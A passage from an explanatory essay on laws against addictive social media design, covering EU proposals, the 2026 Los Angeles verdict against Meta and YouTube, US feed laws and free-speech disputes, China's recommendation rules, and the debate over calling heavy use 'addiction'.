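Children under 13 generally could not open their own accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises. From 15 they could join without permission, though the design rules would protect them until 18. These protections would apply unless the company had established that the user was an adult, so an adult who preferred not to prove her age would get them too.

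The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, covers adults as well and would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Article 17 addresses features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. As Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, companies would for the most part have to let users turn these features off. Turning them off would not change how content is ranked for the user.

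Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", which people usually take to mean decisions to buy something. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposal would explicitly include decisions to continue using a service. This less conspicuous clause could matter more for autonomy. The woman on the video app paid nothing, but a regulator could ask whether the design had distorted her decision to keep watching.

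Article 10 of the proposal would help with this. Its wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface and lacks the DSA's exception for practices that consumer law covers. Breaches could bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal offers less protection for temporary vulnerability. It would let authorities consider a consumer's circumstances, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes a requirement that these be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Bereavement might qualify, but being tired late on a weeknight probably would not.

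Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to prove each case through complex legal assessments. By mid-November, neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position on the proposal, and it would not apply until a year after it came into force.

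### The Los Angeles verdict

American law has no general equivalent of the DSA, and Section 230, a 1996 statute, usually protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore challenged the design of Instagram and YouTube rather than any particular video. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in how they designed or ran their apps, that they had failed to warn of the danger, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm she suffered. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of each. Meta's share was $4.2 million, equal to about nine minutes of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The thousands of similar claims are a much larger threat to the companies.

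Both companies disputed the verdict. An obvious ground for appeal is that design and content are hard to separate, because people keep scrolling only if there is content to see. The jurors also decided only the case of one young woman who started using these services as a child. They did not have to decide whether social media addiction is a medical condition, or whether the same design would wrong an adult.

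Other cases have ended without a ruling. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* (Mackiewicz, 2026) reports that on 26 August Meta settled a case over claims that it had designed features of Instagram and Facebook to foster addictive behaviour in teenagers and had misled the public about safety. A settlement can change a product faster than a trial, but it sets no precedent for other courts.

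### Is a feed a form of speech?

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that prohibit companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both define such a feed, roughly, as one that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device, with exceptions for things like searches and accounts the user has chosen to follow. The European test, in the KIDS Act, is whether a design is likely to cause compulsive use, whereas the American laws define an addictive feed by personalisation. They would therefore cover a personalised feed that nobody looks at for more than a minute, but not an engrossing feed sorted by date.

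In September 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would bar platforms outright from algorithmically recommending content to users under 16, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass 'Addictive' Features Ban* (2026). The US House of Representatives has also passed a bill on children's online safety.

Technology companies object that feeds are speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that a platform that selects posts by its own standards is doing something similar to a newspaper editor. But it expressly left open whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. When NetChoice, a trade association, challenged California's law, a federal appeals court declined in September 2025 to block the feed rules for all companies at once, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works.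 The court did block a rule on hiding like counts.

Companies usually defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what their own behaviour shows they want, but this defence weakens their claim to free speech protection. The more accurately it describes a feed, the less the feed expresses the company's own views. A company has a stronger claim if it argues that its weights and quality rules express editorial judgement, but it can then no longer present the feed as simply reflecting its users' choices. X's decision to give no credit for replies to posts that fish for them would fit the editorial argument well.

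Users have free-speech interests too. A fifteen-year-old may find a useful video about her illness, or people with the same unusual hobby, only because a recommender suggested them. Requiring parental consent doesn't fully protect this interest, because it gives the choice to her parents.

### China's rules

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, which took effect in March 2022, gave users several of these rights earlier and in stronger terms. Companies must offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendation off. If a user turns it off, the company must stop recommending at once. Companies must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe them for recommendations, a requirement that resembles del Valle and Lara's proposal for readable profiles. The rules, which apply to adults as well as children, forbid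 algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending.

The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules therefore give users more power against companies, but they also give the state more power over both. In Raz's terms, autonomy depends on the range of options as well as the ability to choose among them, and a user who can delete any tag still can't see videos that the censors have removed. Another country could, however, adopt the right to switch off recommendation without the censorship.

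### The dispute over "addiction"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, rejects the European category altogether. In its statement on the Digital Fairness Act, Patrick Grady argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, as the EU acknowledges in its own research, and that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction. He adds that a definition that refers to "compulsive" or "excessive" use begs the question, because it could make books and television addictive too.

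The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gambling disorder and gaming disorder but has no entry for social media. A diagnosis of gaming disorder requires that a person has lost control over playing, puts it ahead of other interests, and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. Few people who watch for fifty minutes instead of five would meet that standard. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), found that 18% of the American Instagram users they surveyed considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They also found that describing heavy use as addiction made people feel less in control of it, so the label may somewhat undermine the autonomy it is meant to protect.

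The lack of clinical evidence weakens the proposals less than Grady suggests. Governments regulate plenty of sales practices that don't make anyone ill. For example, a trader who hides the cancel button harms people by getting them to pay for something they no longer want. A law could protect people's time on the same grounds. It would need evidence that a feature keeps people using a service against their own judgement, which is easier to get than evidence of a disorder. The autoplay experiment on Netflix and the experiment on self-imposed time limits are steps towards such evidence, although neither tested a whole feed.

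Grady's third point is the strongest. "Excessive" has no meaning until somebody says how much is too much, and regulators may be tempted to decide that for everyone. Users could set the standard instead, so that use is excessive when it goes beyond what they intended or would choose in advance. By that standard, a long evening with a thriller is sometimes excessive too, although a thriller doesn't adapt to its reader. The standard would also suit adults better than a limit in minutes. Carolina Are, a social media researcher whom Stokel-Walker quotes, thinks courts and policymakers still want to find out whether "addictive" is the correct term.

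Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, by contrast thinks the Digital Fairness Act does too little, because it leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to keep them engaged. She compares the off switches to cookie banners, which companies made hard to navigate and then cited as a reason to weaken privacy law. The Commission considered making companies disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

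Her argument about defaults is persuasive. Meta's test of hidden like counts suggested that far more people will keep a setting that is on by default than will turn it on themselves, so a law that requires only an off switch may affect few users. If autoplay were off by default, anyone who enjoys it could switch it back on, so such a rule would not be a ban. She adds that 58% of the people who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation preferred to opt in to such features. This is weaker evidence, because it leaves out everybody who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are rarely typical users.

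### Autonomy, health and children

The table sorts the main rules by what they chiefly protect.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What changes for them | Chiefly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 25 | Users of most platforms in the EU | No interface that distorts free decisions | Autonomy |
| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | As above; the profiling rule binds only the largest platforms | Ranking criteria, and a feed without profiling | Autonomy |
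| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Users of the largest platforms | The company must assess and reduce risks | Health, children and the public interest |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors, and adults whose age is unproven | No design likely to encourage excessive use | Children |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | All consumers in the EU | A way to turn off autoplay and similar features | Autonomy and health |
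| New York and California feed laws | Minors | No personalised feed without a parent's consent | Children |
| China's 2022 rules | Users in China | A way to turn off recommendation and delete tags | Autonomy against companies, and state control of content |

The rules with the most force are mostly about health and children. In its cases against TikTok, the Commission has to present a loss of self-control as a risk to wellbeing, because the risk assessment covers that kind of harm. A Verfassungsblog post uses the findings to begin developing a theory of digital wellbeing. An adult who spends 300 hours a year on videos against her own judgement, but sleeps well and feels fine, has a weak claim to protection under the Commission's approach.

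Protecting children is also easier to justify. They are still learning to make their own decisions, so a limit on what companies can do to them may help them become autonomous even if it overrides what they want now. The same limit on adults would need a different justification, which is one reason the Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch the design on or off, while the KIDS Act would forbid it for children.

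As an adult in the EU, the woman in the example can already choose a feed that isn't based on profiling if her app is one of the largest. If her app is TikTok and the Commission confirms the November findings, TikTok should give her complaints about what she sees more weight than her viewing time. If the Digital Fairness Act passes in its present form, she could also turn off the endless scroll, but she would have to find the setting and remember to use it in time.
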